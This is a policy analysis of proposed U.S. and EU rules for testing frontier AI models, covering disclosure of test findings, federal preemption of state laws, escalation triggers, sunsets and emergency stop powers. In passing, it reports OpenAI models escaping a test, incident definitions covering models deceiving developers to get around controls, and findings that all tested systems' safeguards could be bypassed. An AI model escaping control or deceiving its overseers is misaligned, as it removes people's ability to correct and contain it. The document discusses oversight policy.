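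The experiment also tested whether a short explanation helps. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown only to lower cholesterol and the other shown to reduce heart attacks. They also chose between a new heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. Schwartz and Woloshin randomly assigned participants to get no explanation, a sentence about the uncertainty, or that sentence plus advice on what to ask for. For the heartburn drugs, the sentence was "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs."

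| Share choosing the drug with less uncertainty | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drugs | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Heartburn drugs | 34% | 53% | 53% |

*U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that one sentence changed the drug choices of 12 to 19 percent of people, and that adding advice had no further effect. Almost half still chose the newer heartburn drug, and all of the choices were hypothetical.

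Small print seems to help less. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed each of 2,239 adults one of four fish oil labels. One label had the claim "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and a note in smaller type on the back that the research was not conclusive. Of the people who saw that label, 60.3 percent thought the product would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9 percent of those whose label made no health claim. The small print therefore did not cancel the effect of the claim, but the experiment can't show whether it helped at all, because nobody saw the claim without it.

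The labels made no significant difference to people who already took fish oil. In a second survey, of 2,164 adults, Assadourian and colleagues used an invented supplement. About 40 percent of those who saw a heart-related claim thought it would help prevent heart attacks, twice the share among those who saw a brain-related claim. If AI buyers behave similarly, a government test will influence them most when a model is new and they have no experience with it.

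None of this shows how people interpret a government test of an AI model, which many will find less familiar than a drug approval. Researchers could cheaply run a similar experiment by showing people the same launch announcement with no mention of a test, with the words "tested by the government", or with those words and a sentence explaining that the government cannot block releases. They could then ask participants whether the government had approved the model and what tasks they would trust it with. The experiment would need separate samples of business buyers and congressional staff, because their mistakes have different consequences.

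### When a test counts against the developer

A test can also make a release look worse. If the NSA's warning about water utilities were public, the company could hardly use the test to defend the release. Customers could ask why it had ignored the advice, and after an attack the victims' lawyers could show that it had known about the danger. In the markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan says this combination of reputational pressure before release and liability afterwards can work for most risks, but not for catastrophes, which it cannot undo.

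The testing institutes have published some findings of this kind. According to DIGIT, the safeguards on every system the British institute tested for its trends report could still be bypassed. But a finding that applies to every system puts little pressure on any one company.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a single model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes published it after the model's launch on 16 July but before the planned release of its weights, while defenders could still prepare and the company could still change its plans. CAISI's DeepSeek reports also covered Chinese models, while the public has often learned of findings about American models from the developers' documents. If the American government publicly criticizes mainly foreign models, people may take its silence about American ones as approval.

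A warning could also have an effect without being published. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, expects that an alarming enough result would lead the executive branch to act, with or without specific authority, and that the major labs would take the hint. The suspension of Fable 5 fits that prediction. But when a company responds in private, outsiders can't tell a model that passed easily from one that needed urgent repairs. Mowshowitz also worries that people could act as if a deal like OpenAI's had fixed frontier risk.

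Whether a test lends approval or takes it away therefore depends largely on who publishes the findings and when.

| Who publishes | When | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | The test lends approval, even after a warning |
| The developer, by choice | At release or later | Mostly lends approval, since the developer can select the findings |
| The developer, by law | At release | Lends or removes approval, depending on the findings |
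| The tester | Before release | Puts most pressure on the developer, but may help attackers |
| The tester | After release | Can remove approval, but people may already depend on the model |

Developers and governments can also affect what gets published by controlling who gets to test. In September, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. The US government, which has been publishing less, would then see the models before the British institute.

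### Keeping a test from looking like approval

Congress could copy the device rule and ban developers from presenting a government test as approval. The ban would have few drawbacks, but it would have to cover true statements that mislead. According to older FDA advice, a label can mislead by omitting relevant facts. By that standard, a developer that advertised its NSA test would have to mention any unresolved warning. The ban would not stop reporters, consultants or politicians from mistaking a test for approval, and a developer that never mentioned the test could keep the warning secret.

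Requiring developers to publish the findings and their response, which OpenAI supports, would deal with that problem if people could understand what they read. FDA drug reviews are public but typically run to hundreds of pages. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe how the FDA approved a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept against the advice of its medical and statistical reviewers. Doctors could not learn of that advice from the label. Schwartz and Woloshin propose a one-page table of each drug's benefits and harms, and report that most consumers understood it and made better decisions. They declared a conflict of interest as shareholders in a company they had co-founded.

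A one-page summary of an AI test could list the hazards tested, any unresolved warnings and the developer's reply. It should also state how much effort went into the test, because the British institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The tester should write the summary, since a developer would have a reason to soften it. For the water utilities, the NSA could say how serious its warning was on the day of release and publish the technical details once the utilities had fixed the flaw.

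The law could also require a plain statement with every release, such as "The government tested this model but did not approve it." The drug experiment suggests that one clear sentence can change some people's choices, and the fish oil experiment suggests putting it next to the claim instead of in small print. The sentence would remind legislators that nobody had the power to block the release.

But the same sentence would appear on every model, safe or dangerous. In the example with 1,000 models, the ban and the statement could at best raise a customer's estimate of the risk from 4.5 percent to the true average of 10 percent. Only publication would show the customer which 105 models had received a warning and carried a 57 percent risk.

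## Federal preemption: when a weak national law limits the states

A federal testing law could leave Americans with less oversight than they have now if it also ended stronger state rules, even if it made every warning public. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does.

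Suppose a new federal law makes developers submit their models for a test, and Illinois already requires a yearly audit. If the federal law sets a floor that states can exceed, developers have to do both, but if it sets a ceiling, they can drop the audit. Dropping it would also weaken protection for customers in other states, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

The earlier calculation assigned a value of 0 to passing no new federal law, which leaves existing state laws in place. If a federal testing law is worth 0.2 by itself but preempts state laws worth 0.15, its net value *w* is only 0.05. If the federal law is worth 0.1 by itself, *w* is −0.05. A federal ceiling on state rules could also lower *q*, the chance of a later upgrade, because states could no longer try out stronger rules for Congress to copy.

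### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

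New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

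Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

None of these laws lets a state block a release, but California may soon go further. In November Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, recommended mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December Newsom was planning an order to help state agencies put new AI laws into effect faster, before legislators had passed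 them.

The recommendations support the view that mandatory testing is a step toward licensing, although the legislature has not yet voted on them. A federal limit on state rules could stop California before anyone learned whether its weak law would lead to a stronger one.

### From a ceiling to a floor in five months

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the three state laws by making their main duties national and letting state attorneys general help enforce them.

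The draft changed some of what it copied. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, so New York would have lost its 72-hour deadline. It would also have ended a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Voluntary standards would have replaced part of another California law, on marking AI-generated images and sound.

A less noticed clause would have barred federal and state governments from using information a company gave CAISI to regulate the activity that information described. It is unclear whether the clause covered CAISI's own test results. Even if it did not, it would have weakened the case for starting with testing.

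Industry, civil society and labor groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which shortened the incident deadline to 72 hours and dropped the clause on information given to CAISI. It also replaced the broad ban with one that barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and testing, and incident reports.

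The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. The word might protect laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

The July text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, restricts states more than the June draft in one respect. The second subject it preempts includes any requirement to obtain approval before releasing a model, or to give outsiders access to a model for testing, when the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. States therefore could not adopt licensing or an access-only mandate, even though the bill itself would not require approval before release. The June draft preserved state laws on the "deployment" of models, which arguably left room for a state license.

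This clause would block most of California's new proposals. The state could not require independent testing or expand incident reporting. The clause does not clearly cover the state's emergency shutdown power or its cap on self-improving AI, although a court might still find that they conflict with the federal system. If the state could not require tests or reports, it would also have trouble knowing when to use the shutdown power.

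On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reports. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place and adds corrective orders. The July text let a government-licensed verifier recommend a fix and required the developer to describe its response, but set no specific penalty for refusing to make it. The government could have stepped in only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

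Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomed the room the proposal leaves for her state's own safeguards.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal power to stop a model |
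|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Bars laws on model development for three years | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Bars new duties on three subjects, with no end date | Emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Keeps stronger state laws | Emergency orders, plus corrective orders |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Keeps stronger state laws | Emergency orders |

Trahan may have lost some Republican support by moving to a floor, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Maloy's position suggests that Republicans are divided on the question.

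### How the emergency power would work

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model in stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order.
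3. To keep the model off the market, the secretary has to make a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The resulting final order lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.

One written finding could therefore support a suspension of up to 135 days, including the provisional period. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison. A developer could challenge a final order in federal court, but generally could not challenge a provisional order until a final one followed.

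In the water utilities example, the secretary would not have to prove that an attack was about to happen. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a serious risk that exists today should be enough. The secretary could also act before going to court, which Anthropic's leaked bill would not allow.

These orders can apply to a model that a company is still developing or using only internally. That would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test.

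The bill rules out other federal action on the same grounds, so officials could not cite an imminent catastrophe to repeat the Fable 5 directive. They could presumably still use export controls for a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

### The case for one national standard

Developers can't train one version of a frontier model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. People in Utah don't elect California's legislature, so they may reasonably want Congress to decide how much risk the country accepts.

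Differing rules also take up the time of people who could be making models safer. If ten states each required their own annual audit, and each audit occupied a company's safety team for six weeks, the audits would take 60 weeks a year, which is more than the team has. Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

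States are also poorly placed to judge some of the dangers. They have little access to classified intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programs. A state might require a company to publish a weakness that the federal government wants to keep secret, or to shut down a model that defenders are using against an attack. Few people know how to test frontier models, so fifty state testing programs would compete with CAISI to hire them.

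A national standard does not have to be weak or depend on a single enforcer. The June draft and the July bill would both let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers, so enforcement could continue if a president lost interest. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on a handful of companies through "a coherent federal standard", according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

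The security and staffing arguments are strong reasons for the federal government to handle classified tests and emergency orders, but weaker reasons to displace the three existing state laws, which mostly require documentation. A company can satisfy both California and New York by reporting an incident within 72 hours. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports. Differing rules would become a serious burden if many states demanded separate audits or imposed conflicting standards, but they have not done so yet.

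### State rules could end before federal rules begin

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside audits of AI companies, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill would restrict states as soon as it is enacted, while several of the new federal duties would start later.

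Suppose the July text became law on 1 March 2027:

- **1 March 2027:** States can no longer enforce their rules on the three subjects, if courts read the clause as its sponsors intend. The commerce secretary can issue emergency orders, and developers have to publish a report with each new model.
- **Late August 2027:** Commerce is due to finish its rules for safety plans and verifiers, and to open a channel for incident reports.
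- **1 March 2028:** Large developers have to publish their safety plans and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow them.
- **A year after Commerce licenses the first verifier:** The largest developers have to start having verifiers assess whether their precautions are good enough. If the first license comes in December 2027, this duty begins in December 2028.

Illinois's audits would therefore stop a year before federal audits had to begin. The deeper assessments would take longer to start and might never start, because the bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for licensing anyone. A department that left CAISI without a permanent director could easily fall behind.

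The July bill would also leave a permanent gap between state and federal requirements for some companies. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years is large enough for SB 53's full requirements, but the bill would require a safety plan and an audit only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion. This developer would still have to publish reports on its models, but no state could make it publish a safety plan.

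The June draft had the same timing problem on a shorter schedule. Its ban on state laws would have lasted three years, but developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans and hire a verifier. The federal duties would have expired with the ban, so the main ones might have applied for only two years.

### How older laws divided the work

The 2016 chemicals reform is a better model because a state generally loses the power to restrict an existing chemical only after the EPA has restricted it or found that it poses no unreasonable risk. Preemption covers only the hazards and uses that the EPA considered.

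States also have to pause new restrictions while the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical. But the pause ends if the agency misses its deadline, which protects states from a federal review that never finishes. Congress kept restrictions that states had adopted before late April 2016 and let states continue to require reports and monitoring. By contrast, the July FRONTIER Act would displace state reporting rules first and leave the federal replacements for later.

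The 2022 federal cosmetics law displaced state rules on the subjects it covered, such as product lists, safety records, recalls and reports of harm. States can still ban or limit ingredients, which the federal law did little to regulate. In 2023, Washington State banned several groups of chemicals from cosmetics, including lead compounds and PFAS. The modest federal law allowed this stronger state action because Congress left the most important subject, ingredients, to the states.

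According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act likewise preempts state law only for functions it takes over. That is largely true of audits and incident reports, but the July text would also bar states from requiring approval before release, even though it creates no federal approval requirement.

Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices link preemption more directly to the depth of federal review. The 1976 device law bars states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In both cases, the Court had to decide whether this clause blocks lawsuits by injured patients, since a verdict against a manufacturer can work like a rule about how to build its product.

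Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed in 1990. The device had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, so the agency had only found it equivalent to older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her lawsuit go ahead because the FDA had not set any specific requirement for the pacemaker's design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval.

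Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter with full FDA approval burst during an operation to open a blocked artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that federal law blocked the main claims against the manufacturer. Medtronic had to make the catheter almost exactly as the FDA had approved it, so a jury that faulted the design would in effect be adding a state requirement. Patients can still sue a company that breaks the FDA's rules.

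Under the reasoning in *Lohr*, an access-only AI test would be a poor basis for displacing state law, because the tester sets no requirement for the model that a stricter state rule could add to or contradict. But both cases interpreted the same statute, and Congress could still write a different one that combines a very shallow test with a broad ban on stricter state rules.

*Riegel* also shows that preemption after a deep review can leave injured patients with nobody to sue if the FDA approves a dangerous design. The July FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable state laws, which should allow most lawsuits against developers. But it would protect licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a verifier that carelessly missed the danger to water utilities would owe the victims nothing.

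### Should preemption grow with the depth of review?

Congress could let federal law displace more state law as federal review becomes more demanding. The older laws suggest a scale of this kind:

| Federal review | State rules it could displace |
|---|---|
| Voluntary or access-only testing | At most, a duplicate of the same test |
| Mandatory publication and incident reports | Reports with the same content, once states receive copies |
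| Audits against a federal standard | State audits for the same hazards, once federal audits are under way |
| Approval before release | State approval for the same hazards |

This would give companies a reason to accept a stronger federal law. Developers that wanted relief from state audits would have to support federal audits, and those that feared a California licensing requirement might prefer a federal one. The chemical industry accepted a similar bargain in 2016.

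The scale has weaknesses. It depends on the form of a review, so an agency that approved every model after a brief look would displace as much state law as a careful one. Companies would also face the most varied rules in the early years, while the federal tester was still learning. And a state might demand the release of secret test results. Congress would have good reason to prevent this even under an access-only law, and could do so with a narrow rule about classified information.

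The most serious objection is that if a testing law needs Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, it may have to include a ceiling on state rules, and refusing one could mean no federal law at all. Supporters of licensing might accept a ceiling in exchange for a law that could stop a dangerous release. They have much less reason to accept one for a law that requires testing but can't block release, because a uniform national rule is the main thing they can offer the industry. Once companies have it, Congress will have little left to trade for their support of licensing.

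## Writing escalation into the law: triggers, sunsets and reviews

If companies would have little reason to accept a veto later, its supporters could try to write the steps toward it into the first law. Congress could require a review of the law, set an end date for it (a sunset clause), or name an event that brings stronger powers into force (an escalation trigger). It could also give the tester more time automatically when a test runs late.

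Congress usually finds it easier to do nothing than to pass another law, so much depends on what each provision does if Congress doesn't act. After a review, the law stays as it was. A sunset clause ends it, and a trigger makes it stronger.

### Reviews that Congress can ignore

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal built their September 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, around a review. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody may release such a model without joining the Department of Energy's testing program and providing what the department requests, which can include the weights, code and training data. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in S.5061.

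The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't say what counts as taking part. An energy secretary could argue that a developer has not taken part until the test is over, which would turn a slow test into an indefinite block. The developer would answer that it only has to join the program and respond to requests. That reading fits the text better, but a court might have to decide.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, predicts that the scheme "would be certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". The bill does little to make that happen, because Congress could ignore the secretary's yearly plans for permanent oversight. The commentary also notes that the bill provides no new funding.

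Even changing which models the bill covers would take a new law. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the secretary can propose a new definition that includes them, but those models would remain exempt from testing unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the change.

The plans would also rest on limited evidence. Daniel Ho of Stanford University wants lawmakers to combine testing with reports of harmful events, according to Biometric Update. The bill has no standing system for such reports, so the secretary might learn little about what tested models did after release. The idea may survive even if the bill fails, since a broader draft from Sen. Blackburn's office has a title with headings that match the bill's.

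California's SB 53 requires a narrower review. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers. The law does not require the department to consider whether the state needs more power. Governor Newsom proposed an emergency shutdown power in November 2026, before the first review was due, so the review clause probably had little to do with his proposal.

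*Article 112* of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to assess by August 2028 whether its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has sufficient powers. Later reports must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency. The Commission has to propose amendments only where it finds them necessary or appropriate.

The act also requires a yearly review of its lists of banned and high-risk uses. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out in May. It covered 3,791 reported incidents, the latest from May 2025, a year earlier. Most participating governments thought it was too early to change the lists because enforcement had not begun. One suggested banning AI systems that create malware to attack critical infrastructure, but the Commission thought other EU laws probably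 covered the risk.

The review did find a potential gap in the act, which did not ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. In July the EU adopted a ban, which took effect on 2 December. The review may not have been the main cause. The Commission had already opened an investigation in January into such images made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

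Reopening a law also gives its opponents a chance to weaken it. The July law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the act's main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Congress can give a review more force by letting its recommendations take effect unless Congress rejects them. It did this to close military bases. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president had approved it, Congress had to pass a resolution to stop the closures. Congress never passed one in the five rounds between 1988 and 2005. But many members already agreed that the military had too many bases and were glad to let someone else choose which to close, while they have no such agreement about licensing AI.

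### Sunsets often end in renewal

Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that a dozen of those states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. The reviews took a lot of time and money. Texas kept its law and has abolished or merged more than 90 agencies since 1977, but it has a permanent commission with its own staff to do the reviews.

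Federal surveillance law suggests that Congress is more likely to reconsider an expiring law when the public knows how it has been used. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let officials demand business records, and Congress renewed it several times while the government secretly used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the practice in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Earlier expiry dates had also forced votes, but Congress made this change only after the public learned of the practice. If test results stay secret, a sunset clause in an AI testing law may produce little more than routine renewals.

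Legislators can also put off the decision. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that in April 2026 both chambers passed a bill extending another set of surveillance powers only until the end of that month.

A law can expire even when it has wide support. A federal program that checked whether chemical plants were protected against terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a senator blocked the quick vote needed to pass the extension in time. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program could lapse the same way after seven years.

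A sunset clause helps those who prefer the rules that apply after a provision expires. Supporters of licensing should therefore want one on any limit on state laws, like the three-year limit in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, but not on the testing body. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back when the limit expired, and developers that wanted a national rule would have to return to Congress and offer something for it.

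### Powers that arrive on a fixed date

The EU AI Act comes closest to putting both steps in one law. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, developers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission of those models and reduce the models' risks, while the AI Office talked with the developers about compliance. The office still prefers such talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it can now demand access to a model for evaluation and have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

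These powers took effect on time even though the EU had just postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The stronger step was already law, so its opponents would have needed an amendment to stop it, which is an advantage over a promise to legislate later. Developers can still release a model without approval, so the powers do not amount to licensing.

Setting a start date also doesn't ensure that the regulator will have enough staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

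The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards were ready. Duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards were available, and no later than December 2027. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. OpenAI's blueprint similarly delays mandatory testing until CAISI is ready, but it sets no deadline. Adding one would stop Congress or the White House from postponing the mandate indefinitely by keeping CAISI weak.

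The 1984 amendments to American hazardous waste law put more pressure on the regulator. The EPA had been years late with rules under an earlier law, and Congress no longer trusted it to act. The amendments phased in a ban on putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills. Companies could still bury waste that met an EPA treatment standard. But under a kind of clause lawyers call a hammer, the ban would apply without a standard if the agency missed the deadline for writing one.

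The EPA issued its rules for solvents and dioxins in November 1986, a day before the ban began, and finished the last group on the day of its deadline in May 1990. A 1985 study by two environmental policy institutes found that the agency had met only about 14 percent of its deadlines under environmental laws. Hazardous waste was a political priority, which explains part of the difference. The threat of a ban also gave industry a reason to want the rules finished, because a late rule could leave companies with nowhere to put their waste.

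The hammer had weaknesses. For some wastes, Congress chose a milder default that let companies keep using certain landfills if they certified that they had no practical alternative. Meeting a deadline also didn't guarantee a good rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the part of the last set of rules that had let companies dilute some wastes without properly treating the toxic chemicals in them.

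An automatic ban on all new frontier models would probably be too harsh to last. In 1985 Congress ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the annual deficit exceeded a target. Officials relied on optimistic forecasts to stay near the targets, which Congress loosened in 1987. In 1990, facing enormous cuts, Congress replaced the system. An AI law needs a default that developers would work to avoid but Congress would be willing to let take effect, such as a temporary hold on a dangerous model.

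### A sample trigger

Suppose Congress added this clause to S.5061:

1. The trigger is met if a developer twice releases a frontier model against a written government warning of a serious danger, or if a critical safety incident occurs.
2. The head of the testing body has ten days to certify publicly that this has happened.
3. Thirty days after that, the commerce secretary gains the power to keep any dangerous frontier model off the market for up to 60 days.
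4. The power does not begin if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within the 30 days.

In the water utilities example, the company releases its model on day 21 against the NSA's advice. Nothing happens, because this is its first offense. A year later it ignores a warning about a second model. The government may have to wait another 40 days before it can order that model off the market, and if the company has published the weights, the order will come too late.

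The word "twice" also leaves a large gap. With about five frontier developers, the industry could ignore five warnings before any one company had ignored two. Congress could close most of this gap by counting ignored warnings across the industry, so that the second would trigger the power to block release, whichever company ignored it. Each developer would then have a reason to press the others to heed warnings.

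Forty days is far too long to wait after an incident such as a model escaping its developer's control. In such cases, the power should begin as soon as an official certifies the incident, and Congress could cancel the power afterwards.

The result would depend heavily on the definition of an incident. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of loss of control includes any AI system that deviates from its operators' rules. Ordinary chatbots routinely do that, so they would meet the trigger almost immediately. If the clause instead required actual harm on the scale set in Anthropic's leaked draft, the power would take effect only after a catastrophe.

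The July FRONTIER Act is a better starting point. Its critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The escape of OpenAI's models in July would probably count as loss of control, although nobody was hurt. Under this version, the government would have gained a stop power that summer without waiting for a disaster.

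### Who certifies the event?

The head of the testing body knows the facts but works for the president. The White House could tell a tester not to certify an event or issue a written warning, just as it told CAISI to pause its public reports. Even without pressure, a cautious tester might call a serious danger an "observation" to avoid a fight. An agency that wanted more power could issue formal warnings about minor flaws. The law could limit both understating and overstating danger by requiring the tester to give a grade on a fixed scale after every test, and by counting only the most serious grade towards the trigger.

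Developers could game the clause as well. If the NSA's test takes 35 days, a company that releases its model on day 21 has not ignored a warning, because none has arrived. The clause should therefore count a company as ignoring a warning if its model is still on sale a week after the warning arrives. It should also treat a preview for thousands of selected customers as a release, to avoid the gap that let Richardson-Merrell distribute thalidomide.

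A company might also release its second model through a subsidiary. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with a similar problem by applying its emergency orders to a developer's affiliates and successors. An order also covers modified versions of the model unless it provides otherwise.

The Constitution allows Congress to make an official's power depend on a later finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports from countries whose own duties he found unfair. Congress has to give the official enough guidance. The sample clause could do this by defining the event, the danger and the duration of an order.

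Congress has less freedom over how to cancel the power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overrule an immigration decision, because a vote with legal force has to pass both chambers and go to the president. If the president wanted to keep the stop power, its opponents would need two thirds of each chamber to end it. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. The words "unless Congress votes otherwise" may therefore do little to reassure companies.

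Congress can't avoid the problem of presidential control by having its own auditor certify the event. The automatic budget cuts of 1985 depended on a report from the head of GAO, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give that job to an official it could remove. Outside auditors could still publish the facts, which would make them harder for an official to ignore. A trigger tied to a calendar date avoids most of this problem because no one has to certify it.

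### When the test runs late

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer can release its model if CAISI misses its deadline. American law had the same default for drugs before 1962 and for new chemicals before 2016. Khan points out in a markup of the blueprint that the requirement therefore "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

An automatic extension would work better when a test is simply slow. For the 35-day test in the earlier example, one 21-day extension would move the deadline to day 42, so the warning would arrive a week before release instead of two weeks after it.

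Extensions don't help much when there are too few testers. Suppose the agency can test one model a month and developers submit 20 a year. With automatic permission, about eight models a year go on sale without a finished test. With unlimited extensions, eight models are waiting after a year, and a new one waits about eight months for its test to begin. After two years the wait is 16 months. The access-only law would then be a very slow form of licensing, even for harmless models.

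Congress could allow one extension if the testing agency explains in writing what remains to be done. Once the extension ran out, the developer could release the model but would have to tell customers that the government had not finished testing it. To address the staff shortage, the law could automatically raise a fee on frontier developers whenever the agency missed more than one deadline in ten, and let the agency spend the money on hiring without a new vote in Congress. To keep the agency from collecting more just by working slowly, an outside auditor would have to confirm that it lacked staff before the fee went up.
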